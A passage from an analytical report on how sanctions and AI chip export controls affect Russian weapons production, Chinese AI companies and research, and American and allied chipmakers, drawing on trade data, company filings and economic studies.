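Most Russian weapons run on ordinary chips, so the broad sanctions matter more to arms production than the AI chip thresholds. Feldstein and Brauer reported for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 that factories got around the sanctions by using the kind of chips found in dishwashers. Factories added heat sinks and insulation because these chips tolerate temperature less well than military-grade parts. Russia bought 98% of its components through third countries. Its supply of transistors and processors fell steeply in 2022 and then returned to pre-war levels.

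#### Imports and prices

Newer figures suggest a larger effect. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, by Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) of the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), covers fifty types of "common high priority" (CHP) goods, from integrated circuits to machine tools, that the United States and its allies consider critical to Russian weapons. Because Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data, the tracker adds up what other countries report selling to it. The total has fallen by more than half in value, although the war has increased the need for such goods. China's share has risen from 25–30% before the war to about 75%.

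They measured the price effect by comparing what Russia pays with what other buyers pay:

premium = (Russia's price ÷ other buyers' price) − 1

Russia's premium on Chinese goods reached about 300% in 2025, meaning it paid about four times as much as China's other customers. Across all suppliers, its premium over the average world price has been below 50% for most of the war. Both figures can be right because Chinese goods are often cheaper than the world average. For example, if a part costs $10 on average worldwide and China charges Russia $14 but other customers $3.50, Russia pays 300% more than those customers but only 40% more than the world average.

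Part of the premium may not be due to sanctions, since Russia was already paying China more than others did in 2021, perhaps for better versions of the same goods. Economists at the Bank of Finland avoided some of this problem by measuring how prices changed over time. They found that the price Russia paid for Chinese export-controlled goods rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar goods sent elsewhere (The Moscow Times, *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*, 2025). For example, China's sales of ball bearings to Russia rose 76% in value but fell 13% in volume in the same study, so the price roughly doubled (Ukrinform, *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*).

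When parts become more expensive, a weapon's cost rises only in proportion to their share of that cost. If imported parts make up a fifth of a missile's cost and their price rises by 87%, the missile costs about 17% more, and the same budget buys about 15% fewer missiles. A government that has put its economy on a war footing can often find the extra money.

The trade figures also omit the United Arab Emirates and cover Hong Kong only in part, and both are suspected transit points. KSE Institute (2026) acknowledged in June that public data cannot separate Chinese products from Western ones that pass through China. Its third-quarter tracker is titled *Official Trade Data May Understate Russia's Imports of War-Critical Goods*. The fall in imports is therefore probably smaller than first estimated. It also differs from the recovery Carnegie found because KSE's total covers all fifty categories,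 while Carnegie's finding concerned transistors and processors.

#### Delays and defective parts

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often sanctions cause Russian weapons to fail. The best evidence comes from Russian courts. Euromaidan Press' *Sanctions hit harder than bombs* describes The Insider's review of rulings involving nine defence contractors. In one case a buyer rejected Chinese programmable chips because they didn't work with the defence ministry's software. In another, scratches suggested that a supplier had sold used chips as new. A shipyard sued over a sonar system for two warships after the maker could not get foreign parts, and the supposedly Russian replacements turned out to contain foreign chips too. These cases show how supply breaks down but not how often, because successful deliveries do not end up in court.

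Hawn, in *Military-Industrial Complex and Sanctions Impact*, cites a count of 454 recorded hits from 15,011 Shahed drone launches between August 2024 and March 2025, a hit rate of 3%. Ukrainian air defence and jamming surely explain far more of the misses than poor components do, so the hit rate doesn't measure component failure.

Isabelle Facon (2026), in *The Russian arms industry and sanctions*, describes other signs of strain, including counterfeit parts, late deliveries and trouble paying suppliers abroad. The Russian military admitted that microelectronics had become 30% more expensive. Facon also notes that Russia has increased its output of shells, missiles, tanks and air defence systems, and that its industry is used to working with what it has. She thinks the industry is more likely to degrade slowly than to collapse.

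#### Have the sanctions failed?

Russia's rising weapons output is strong evidence for the view that the restrictions have failed. Russia went on importing high-priority goods on a large scale until at least mid-2025, according to RUSI's *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia's War Machine*. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions* reports that at least half of the Russian companies supplying the arms industry remain off the sanctions lists. By that account, the policy has failed partly because governments have not fully applied it.

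Hawn replies that output is a poor test because sanctions pushed Russia away from precise modern weapons and towards simpler ones, such as shells, refurbished tanks and glide bombs. But a long war of attrition would have created demand for huge quantities of shells anyway, and Hawn does not separate the two causes. A future decline in output would not prove him right either, since it could have other causes. Golts (2026), in *Russia's military-industrial complex*, says production has already peaked, mainly because Russia has nearly used up the Soviet weapons it was restoring.

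The claim that sanctions limit scale is most convincing for advanced equipment. Analysts at Chatham House, a London think tank, offer the rule of thumb that the more advanced a Russian weapon is, the more its production depends on imports. They expect the industry to stay "good enough" to threaten Ukraine while falling further behind NATO and China. A cheap drone with a Jetson module fits neither side's expectations well. Its capabilities are advanced, but its only advanced part is a consumer product that sanctions can make more expensive but not scarce.

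Computer-controlled machine tools are the only group on the KSE list whose imports have grown since 2022. Russia used to buy most of them from countries that now sanction it. With no other choice, it now buys them from China at about four times the price that China's other customers pay.

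## Civilian research and industry in China and Russia

Civilian users are more exposed to the chip controls than many weapons are. Companies and scientists train and run most of their large AI models in data centres, where the controlled chips are used, whereas a drone can fly on a module sold to hobbyists. The evidence of harm to civilian users is uneven. Chinese AI companies and people close to them have described delays and rationed service in some detail. The evidence on scientists is mostly predictions, and the best measurements of how American restrictions affect Chinese firms concern the Entity List, not the chip rules.

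### How a shortage reaches civilian work

A company with a popular model has to divide its chips between its users and its own researchers. Suppose it has 10,000 chips and uses 6,000 to answer users' questions. If use grows by half and the company can't get more chips, serving users takes 9,000 and leaves the researchers 1,000 instead of 4,000. The company can protect its experiments only by turning customers away, letting the service slow down or charging more, any of which would affect the businesses that rely on the service.

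Chinese chips can replace some of the restricted ones, but switching takes engineers time. AI programs depend on small routines that do the matrix arithmetic, and developers have spent well over a decade tuning these for Nvidia's CUDA software. Engineers who move a model to a Huawei chip must find or write a replacement for every missing routine, check that the results still match, and adjust how data moves between chips. They may have to repeat this work if they change suppliers, because Chinese chip makers use different software. Chinese suppliers had 41% of the country's AI server market in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, but China had to roll back demands that companies use domestic chips for training.

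In late 2024 a government-backed Chinese think tank advised data centres to stay with Nvidia because switching was so expensive, according to Tom's Hardware Italia's *Data center cinesi obbligati a usare chip Nvidia*. The article also cites a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which put average utilisation of AI chips below 40% and attributed this partly to mixtures of hardware that are hard to manage together. Raising utilisation from 40% to 60% would yield 50% more work from the same chips. Some of the shortage is therefore due to how Chinese data centres use the chips they have, though the controls probably made the mixtures worse by pushing buyers towards whatever they could get.

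The shortage is clearest in the price of the newest chips. A rack of Nvidia B300s that costs about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If the rack holds eight chips, as the price suggests, and they run continuously for four years, the hardware alone costs $10 per chip-hour in China and about $2.10 elsewhere. The Chinese price is what smugglers charge, including a premium for the risk of getting caught, and most Chinese users never pay it.

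Older chips carry a smaller premium. Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October for about $62,500 each, roughly twice what a large customer would pay. Shenzhen University paid 769,800 yuan for three H100s in September, according to The Insider's *Китайские военные университеты закупают запрещенные американские ИИ-чипы Nvidia в обход санкций США*. That is around $37,000 each, perhaps a fifth above the American price, and small orders usually cost more anyway.

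### Chinese AI companies

In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within days it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had come close to the limit of its computing capacity. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that many users also found K3 noticeably slower than its American rivals. At 8 bits per parameter, one copy of K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes, so it needs at least 35 H100s, compared with nine for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model.

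The shortage of machines, which any start-up with a sudden success can face, limited how many people could use K3. It did not stop Moonshot from building a strong model, since K3 beat leading American models on some benchmarks. A year earlier, Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, wrote in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that the controls did not prevent competitive Chinese models but might hinder companies from deploying them at scale.

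#### Late models

Delays in new models are harder to attribute to chip restrictions. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. People familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. They expected the new rule on remote access to push the release into early 2027 or later.

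Moonshot depends more on rented chips abroad. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. One person with knowledge of its operations said the company expects the interval to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. In that worst case, K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027. Under the earlier rules, Moonshot's releases stayed six months apart.

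Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that defences against distillation affect the later refinement of a model, and so the minor releases that come soonest. Limits on remote access affect pre-training, the long first stage that a flagship model needs. If he is right, the effect of the November rule should appear during 2027, and a delayed model in 2026 would be little evidence of it.

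Moonshot has looked abroad for computing power. It dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, then discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe to serve users. Under one proposal, it would have paid 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia has also capped its cloud partners' sales to Chinese customers at 49% of their services, the same outlet reports. No regulation requires this cap, although criticism from American lawmakers probably prompted it.

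#### Cloud companies and their customers

Alibaba's loss is the largest that any Chinese company has put a figure on. On 19 November 2026, the day the remote access rule took effect, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect the next year's products. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in the next financial year and by more than 50% again in 2028, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. Cloud and computing revenue had just grown 53% to 61 billion yuan in a quarter, as Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings* reported. If growth would otherwise have stayed at 53%, the slowdown would reduce revenue by roughly 20 to 56 billion yuan ($3 billion to $8 billion) a year.

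That estimate attributes the whole slowdown to the rule, as Wu did. It may be too high, because executives have an incentive to blame a foreign government for a disappointing forecast. Wu also kept the company's revenue target for 2031, so he regards the loss as a delay. Alibaba already trains its next Qwen model on its own chips, and Wu said domestic computing power was growing faster than the company had expected, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. But he also said 2027 and 2028 would probably be the tightest years for compute in China.

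Tencent had no AI chip supply of its own. Its investment fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting chips, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. Money is a second limit, according to the same report. The 13 Chinese firms it covers plan to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026. Meanwhile, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu went from 170 billion yuan of spare cash flow in 2025 to a deficit of 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

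At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the 3.4 million chips in the American licence applications would cost $85 billion to $102 billion, at least 60% of what those 13 firms plan to invest this year. Chinese companies could not have paid for that many on top of their existing plans, so part of the apparent shortage would remain even if Washington approved every sale.

Smaller companies feel scarcity through cloud prices, which rose sharply in 2026. Alibaba Cloud raised some prices by up to 34% in April, and Baidu by up to 30%. Zhipu raised its prices for software developers by 30%, 20% and 10% between February and April, according to UDN's *陸AI算力漲價潮一波波 阿里雲一個月漲兩次*. If all three rises applied to the same product, its price went up by 72% in total.

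The controls cannot explain all of the Chinese cloud price increases. Alibaba told customers that global demand and hardware costs were responsible, according to TechRadar's *Alibaba Cloud bumps prices by up to 34% due to AI demand*, and Toyo Keizai's *中国のクラウド大手がAI利用料を相次ぎ値上げ･有料化､需要急増に加え半導体高騰も響く* notes that Amazon and Google had raised their prices first. Memory chips are in short supply worldwide. Isolating the effect of the controls would require comparing the Chinese increases with those abroad for the same service, and these announcements do not allow that comparison.

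### Universities

Soon after the October 2022 rule, Science|Business' *US chip embargos threaten Chinese civilian science* predicted collateral damage to Chinese AI researchers first, and then possibly to any scientist who needed a supercomputer. The A100, which the rule restricted, was the third most popular chip in AI research papers that year.

Chinese universities still get restricted chips, but in small numbers. Reuters examined 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found universities and institutes buying or renting the chips through Chinese suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*. Shenzhen University's three H100s have 240 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to fully retrain a model with about 15 billion parameters. Tencent, by comparison, has a deal to lease 100,000 chips in South-East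 Asia.

Universities elsewhere are short of chips too. India faces no country-wide control, but its universities are sharing machines because they cannot afford enough of their own, according to Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch as AI research drives demand*. One university in Cochin rents time on its 24 A100s to other institutions. Companies outbid universities in most countries, so the controls explain only the additional gap in China.

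Publication counts show no collapse in Chinese AI research. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) found China ahead in both total and highly cited AI papers. The study did not test the effects of the controls, and it warns that citation counts partly reflect the size and habits of a country's own research community. Publication counts also miss work that researchers gave up, since a professor who wanted to train a large model but wrote about a small one instead still adds one paper.

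A study of another American measure suggests how researchers might test the effect of chip restrictions on civilian research. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) studied the China Initiative of 2018, which made research collaboration between the United States and China harder and reduced its funding. They compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans, and estimated that the initiative cut the first group's yearly citations by 6%. Productive researchers in fields that Americans dominate lost more.

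A similar study of chips could compare Chinese groups that relied on A100s before 2022 with groups in the same field that did not. It would have to account for the effects of the China Initiative, because the researchers with the closest American ties may also have used the most American hardware.

### Cars, medicines, weather and simulation

Outside the AI companies, the number of chips a field needs varies enormously, and so does its exposure to the controls.

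| Work | Typical hardware | Controlled for China? | Basis for judging the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training driving software | Thousands of data-centre chips | Yes | Licence requests show demand |
| Running it in a car | One or two car computers | Generally not | Technical thresholds |
| Training protein models | Hundreds of A100-class chips for weeks | Yes | Calculation from published training runs |
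| Training weather models | Fewer than 200 older chips for weeks | Depends on the chip | Calculation from published training runs |
| Physical simulation | Supercomputers with strong 64-bit arithmetic | Yes, for large machines | Early predictions |

#### Automated driving

Companies train self-driving systems on recorded video in data centres, then run them on a computer in the car. Many Chinese carmakers have used Nvidia's Drive Orin for this computer. It performs 254 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, giving it a TPP of 2,032, well within the exemption for chips not meant for data centres. Companies such as Nio and XPeng also design their own chips, but may find it harder to get them made under the November 2026 rule, which is stricter with chip factories.

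Training AI models is the civilian work most exposed to the restrictions. BIS approved the sale of 4,000 H200s to BYD, so at least one carmaker wanted controlled chips in quantity. At a third of their top speed, those chips would take about three months to perform 10^25 operations, the amount used to train a leading language model in 2023. The approval does not show how far BYD fell behind without the chips. Alibaba reported in November that automotive and biotechnology customers were using more of its cloud, which suggests that the restrictions at worst slowed the growth in their computing. Those customers are paying more, however, because Alibaba added 30% to the price of a storage service used for driving data.

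#### Protein modelling and drug discovery

Protein models predict the shapes of molecules or propose new molecules. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to drugs and other molecules, on 256 A100s for about 20 days. That is about 123,000 chip-hours, or 39,000 on H200s at the same efficiency. At the 11 yuan an hour that Northwestern Polytechnical paid, the run would cost about 430,000 yuan, half the price of the university's two H200s. Failed attempts would make the total several times higher, but a well-funded institute could still pay it. ByteDance and Baidu have published their own models of this kind.

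The largest scientific models need more chips. ESM3, an American model that generates proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, and a thousand H100s would need five weeks to do that. A Chinese university would struggle to get that many chips, but a large company could. Running a trained model takes little computing power, and the slow steps in developing a drug are laboratory work and clinical trials. Even a serious chip shortage would therefore delay new medicines much less than new models.

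#### Weather and climate

Huawei's Pangu-Weather, published in 2023, was one of the first AI models to beat a leading conventional forecasting system on many measures. Its developers trained four versions, each on 192 Nvidia V100s for about 16 days. The V100 dates from 2017 and falls below the thresholds because of its TPP of about 2,000 and its large area. Sixteen H100s could do all four training runs in a little over three months. Once trained, the model produces a global forecast in seconds on one chip.

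Weather agencies also run conventional physics models, mostly on ordinary processors, to produce training data for AI models. Climate models, which simulate decades, can use far more computing but also run largely on ordinary processors. This implies that the chip rules have little effect on forecasting. Any harm would come from the older bans on particular supercomputing centres.

#### Scientific computing

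Chemists, physicists and engineers need 64-bit arithmetic, at which AI chips are comparatively weak. The October 2022 rule still affects them, because it requires a licence for American goods that go into any Chinese supercomputer of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits in a limited space. About 2,900 H100s reach that speed. The requirement applies whether the machine is for cancer research or warheads.

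China's own exascale machines reduce the effect of the restrictions on scientists who can get time on them. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, for a simulation on a computer with Chinese processors. Moving software to such a machine can take a specialist team months. A small chemistry group that uses a standard CUDA program has no such team and will probably keep using its old Nvidia cards.

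### What studies of Chinese firms measure

The most careful estimate of financial harm comes from Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*. The three economists work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. They followed 149 firms on the Entity List between 2012 and 2024 and compared them with similar firms that the United States had not yet listed:

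effect of listing = average change at listed firms − weighted average change at unlisted firms

Unlisted firms are weighted so that, as a group, they resemble the listed firms. An unlisted firm whose characteristics gave it a probability p of being listed has weight p ÷ (1 − p), so a firm with a 50% chance counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a firm can carry its debts, which suggests that most listed firms survived.

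These effects are large, but they do not measure the effect of the chip rules, because listing restricts practically every American product, not only advanced chips. The economists also required three years of data after listing, so firms that Washington added after 2022 do not appear. They had enough data on only 149 of 1,227 listed Chinese entities and could not see whether a firm had moved business to a new company under another name. Customers who left a listed firm may have gone to its unlisted rivals, in which case the industry as a whole lost less than the 58% figure suggests.

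Some evidence suggests that restrictions lead Chinese firms to do more research. Albertson and colleagues cite a study of a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses, which found that Chinese firms exposed to it raised research spending by roughly half and patented more. Several studies of the Entity List also find more research and more patents, though the patent evidence is not unanimous. A firm can lose half its sales and still patent more because it is trying to replace the parts it lost, and patents are a poor guide to whether the replacements work.

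### Whether scarcity makes engineers more efficient

Others claim the opposite, that the controls helped Chinese AI by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that the rules might be speeding up China's progress. A conference paper from April 2026, *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, reports that gains on AI benchmarks followed successive restrictions on Nvidia's chips. But benchmark scores were rising everywhere in those years, so this timing is weak evidence that the restrictions caused the gains.

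DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, remains the best example of a Chinese lab adapting to restricted chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how DeepSeek made up for the slow links between its H800s by dividing work among them better. V3 also uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit numbers.

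Saving arithmetic in these ways is useful to anyone, and American laboratories were already using similar designs. But DeepSeek also had to work around the H800's slow links, and it did so by using 20 of the 132 computing units on each chip, about 15%, to manage traffic instead of doing arithmetic. With H100s it could probably have kept some of those units for arithmetic, so in this case the restriction led to clever engineering but a worse result than if DeepSeek had been free to buy the better chips.

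DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million assumes a price of $2 for each of its 2.788 million chip-hours. Allen, who favours the controls, told the House science committee that there was some merit to the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI companies. But he rejected the further conclusion that good AI no longer needs huge numbers of advanced chips.

His second point follows from simple arithmetic:

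effective computing power = number of chips × work done per chip

If an American laboratory has 16 times as many chips as a Chinese one and both adopt a method that doubles the work per chip, the American laboratory can still do 16 times as much work. A more efficient method changes that ratio only while its discoverer keeps it secret, and DeepSeek published most of its methods. Greater efficiency does let a laboratory reach a fixed standard with fewer chips. The Stanford AI Index found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A hospital that needs only that standard gained far more from cheaper models than it lost from more expensive chips.

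#### Open models and code copying

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the response to American policy directly. They counted how often developers copied ("forked") projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, around four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023, and the rule of December 2024. Forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers they associated with China, and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States.

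The method for locating developers weakens this result. Jin and colleagues assigned every copy made up to hour 17 of the day to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub's public records use universal time, and if the team did too, the Chinese group includes Europe's whole working day and mornings in New York. The apparent Chinese response could therefore have come from developers almost anywhere.

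Two of the dates also make the results harder to interpret. The week before the October 2022 rule was China's National Day holiday, which lowers the baseline. The study compared these projects with ones unrelated to language models, which should correct for the holiday but not for DeepSeek's release of V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule. That release would have drawn developers to language models even without the rule.

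The same team found more Chinese papers, relative to American ones, on compressing models, adapting them efficiently and running them on small devices. But it measured the gap in the number of papers rather than in these topics' share of each country's research, so the gap would also have widened if Chinese scientists had published more on every subject.

A shortage of chips gives a laboratory a plausible reason to publish its models, because a company that can't serve the world from its own chips can let others run the model on theirs. When Moonshot stopped taking subscriptions for K3, it was already planning to release the parameters about a week later. But the Chinese government was encouraging open and collaborative innovation in 2015 and wrote open source into its five-year plan in 2021, before any country-wide chip controls existed. The controls probably strengthened a policy that Chinese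 companies had other reasons to follow.

### Russia's civilian AI companies

Before 2022, Russia's two main AI developers, the bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, bought Nvidia's chips as any Western firm did. Suppliers delivered and installed them, and Sber's Christofari supercomputer had a link to Microsoft's cloud for extra capacity. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* describes how the invasion of Ukraine ended this by breaking nearly all the supply chains, and even Russia's own Baikal processors were made in Taiwan.

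Small trading firms then built up a grey market, and Moscow State University assembled its MSU-270 supercomputer from grey-market imports. T-invariant, an independent outlet that covers Russian science, estimates that buying this way leaves Russia two to three years behind, because chips become easy to smuggle only once they are common. The grey market could not supply an order for 200,000 H100s because enforcement agencies would notice. The free software that AI developers use is still easy to get.

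Russian developers say they trail by three to five years in generative AI, and a hardware lag of two to three years would account for much of that gap. T-invariant also cites a lack of money, because the war had cost around $300 billion in three years and left little for data centres. T-invariant's account of the civilian companies comes from informed observers and includes no figures for lost sales or cancelled projects.

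The war has also changed what Russian AI specialists work on. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and ITMO University in St Petersburg now have centres that develop drone swarms. Katerina Tikhonova, President Putin's daughter and the head of Moscow State University's AI institute, named drones and the oil and gas industry as Russia's priorities for AI. She conceded that the country follows trends in supercomputing rather than setting them.

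Sanctions reinforce this shift, because a team that cannot get thousands of H100s can still do good work on a drone that needs one small module. The ban on data-centre chips therefore hinders Russian chatbot development more than drone development, which is the opposite of what a policy aimed at the armed forces is meant to do. Military contracts and wartime budgets would have drawn engineers toward military work even without sanctions.

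Part of Yandex escaped the restrictions by leaving Russia. Its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024, kept several international businesses and renamed itself Nebius. It now rents out Nvidia's newest chips from data centres in Europe and the United States.

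## Costs and gains for the United States, its allies and other countries

American companies lose a sale for every chip the controls keep out of China, unless they can sell it to somebody else. In 2026 Nvidia and AMD mostly could, because buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than the two companies could make. Companies without such excess demand have had a harder time. Since November the controls have also burdened data-centre operators in Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, who now need American licences for the chips they install.

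### What the chip companies lost

The companies report write-offs, which record stock and orders that have lost their value, and lost sales, which are their own estimates of what they would have sold. In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement for the H20 would reduce its sales by about $8.0 billion in the following quarter. Its revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion, so it might have been about a sixth higher without the restriction.

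AMD's equivalent of the H20 was the MI308, a cut-down chip for China. AMD estimated the cost of the same restriction at about $800 million in stock and purchase commitments, according to PurePC's *Departament Handlu USA zezwala na sprzedaż akceleratorów AMD MI308 na rynku chińskim* (2025). TweakTown's *AMD gets export licenses approval for China-specific Instinct MI308 GPUs* (2025) reported that by November 2025 AMD had some licences for the MI308 but still left it out of its sales forecast.

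| Restriction | Company | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American licence requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Nvidia | $4.5 billion | Recorded write-off |
| The same, sales from May to July 2025 | Nvidia | About $8.0 billion | Company forecast |
| American licence requirement for the MI308, April 2025 | AMD | About $800 million | Company forecast |
| Chinese limits on the H200, first half of 2026 | Nvidia | $0.4 billion | Recorded write-off |

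In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) blamed the Chinese government for the last of these losses, its failure to sell all the H200s it had licences for. It also said that it could not pass any of the 25% tariff on these chips to its customers. On the $2.4 billion of H200s it sold to China in the next quarter, the tariff would come to about $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at their sale price. The US Treasury is therefore one of the few clear winners from the licensed sales.

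### Whether lost sales mean less research

Designing a chip costs the same however many people buy it, so each extra customer helps pay for the next design. ITIF uses this argument to support selling the H200. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs, which leaves plenty for research. It currently spends a little over 7% of its revenue on research. If that share stayed the same, losing $8 billion of sales a quarter would cut its research spending by about $2.3 billion a year.

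Losing sales in China has not visibly made Nvidia drop any projects. In the quarter to July 2026, when China accounted for less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, Nvidia spent $7.05 billion on research and development, 64% more than a year earlier, while its revenue grew by 106%. In the same quarter it spent $25.7 billion on dividends and share buybacks, more than three times its research budget. In the quarter to October, when revenue reached $115.8 billion, it returned another $28.1 billion to shareholders (Nvidia, 2026). With that much spare cash, the company can afford any project it considers worthwhile.

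The controls could still reduce research by making chipmakers expect a smaller future market. The largest plausible loss assumes that Nvidia would otherwise have sold China all 3.4 million chips in the licence applications, for perhaps $85 billion to $102 billion. At Nvidia's present ratio of research spending to revenue, those sales would correspond to $6 billion to $7.5 billion of research, about a quarter of what the company now spends in a year. A realistic figure is much lower, because Chinese firms could hardly have paid for so many chips and Nvidia would have needed the factory capacity to make them.

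AMD was more exposed, because $800 million was about 9% of its sales in the third quarter of 2025. A year later its data-centre revenue had nearly doubled to a record $8.55 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *AMD forecasts $17 billion fourth-quarter revenue* (2026).

#### The New York Fed study

The best measurement of harm to American suppliers concerns an earlier kind of control. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines what happened to American companies when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. It compares each supplier with other American exporters to China in the same industry and of similar size, from three years before the listing to three years after.

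Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to the comparison group. Banks charged these companies more for loans, but their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. The suppliers also stopped selling to some Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. They did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the lost sales.

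The study also found that suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% on average in the weeks after a listing. Across 156 companies, that amounts to a loss of $130 billion in market value, the study's best-known figure. This total adds up losses from separate events between 2010 and 2022 and does not describe a lasting loss. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a related paper by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that the affected shares later recovered.

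The study provides good evidence that blacklisting a customer hurts its suppliers, but little evidence about research spending, which its main results do not cover. It also does not test the country-wide chip rules, because its company accounts end in 2022. The estimated harm may look larger because, when a customer was listed several times, the economists kept a supplier only if the first listing had also caused the sharpest fall in the supplier's share price. This removed 17 of 156 cases, and including them gave similar but less precise results.

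Economic theory doesn't settle whether the harm is worth it. Crosignani and colleagues cite one model in which restrictions can be the leading country's best policy even though they reduce the value of its own companies, and another in which broad semiconductor restrictions raise American welfare. The second model includes technology transfers, so its result depends on the assumed size of those transfers.

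### When a ban frees chips for other buyers

AI chips have recently been in short supply, so a maker that loses a customer is less likely than usual to be left with unsold stock. Nvidia reported supply constraints in August 2026, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce worldwide. The Institute for Progress argues that under these conditions selling H200s to China leaves fewer chips for other buyers, because the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips depend on much of the same supply of memory, processor manufacturing and packaging.

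Two H200s use roughly the same materials as one B300, the best Blackwell chip, because an H200 has one large processor die and 141 gigabytes of memory, while a B300 has two dies and 288 gigabytes. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved for China, treated as H200s, would have displaced about 440,000 B300s, or about 6% of the American output that the institute expected for 2026. China would have gained the equivalent of only 387,000 B300s, so the rest of the world would have given up slightly more computing power than China received. The roughly 90,000 chips that Nvidia actually shipped displaced at most 45,000 B300s, under 1% of expected output.

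The calculation assumes that Nvidia would have had to make the chips specially. Selling H200s already in stock takes no supply from other buyers, and Nvidia wrote off some of that stock in 2026. The calculation also assumes that memory and factory slots limit supply. Nvidia says that customers also lack land, electricity, buildings and capital, and freeing a chip for a buyer without the power to run it does not ease any shortage.

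A ban on sales to China eases shortages most in its first year or two. Over a few months the supply of memory is nearly fixed, so memory sold to one buyer is unavailable to others. Over several years suppliers build factories to match their orders, and Chinese orders would help to pay for them. Nvidia raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026, which suggests that the industry is expanding fast without China.

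Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad also limits how many chips the controls free for other customers. If ByteDance cannot buy Blackwell chips for Beijing and rents them in Johor instead, its demand still takes up the same factory capacity. Until November 2026, the controls moved much of China's demand for the best chips abroad without removing it. The remote access rule should free more chips for other customers, to the extent that BIS enforces it.

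The largest American cloud companies would probably get most of the freed chips, since they already account for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. People who never use an AI chip could also benefit from the memory saved. AI servers have taken so much memory that laptop makers have run short and prices have risen, according to The Straits Times' *AMD sales forecast tops estimates on soaring AI chip demand* (2026), and AMD's sales of PC and gaming chips fell by 8%. But the memory in the chips that China did not get is small compared with the worldwide shortage.

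### Suppliers in allied countries

Companies in allied countries can gain from American controls that do not bind them. Crosignani and colleagues examined 6,372 non-American suppliers to Chinese firms, 600 of which sold to firms on American export control lists. These suppliers' revenue rose after their customers were listed, and it rose more for those in countries allied with the United States. Their profits also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. The listed Chinese firms replaced American suppliers mostly with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before.

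ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, is the study's main example. Chinese firms bought more of its equipment for several years, until the Dutch government restricted exports under American pressure. Allied governments that join the controls therefore give up sales that the controls had brought their companies. Samsung lost its Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory when the American ban took effect at the end of 2024, but this memory is so scarce that the company should have little trouble finding other buyers.

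### Data centres in South-East Asia and Brazil

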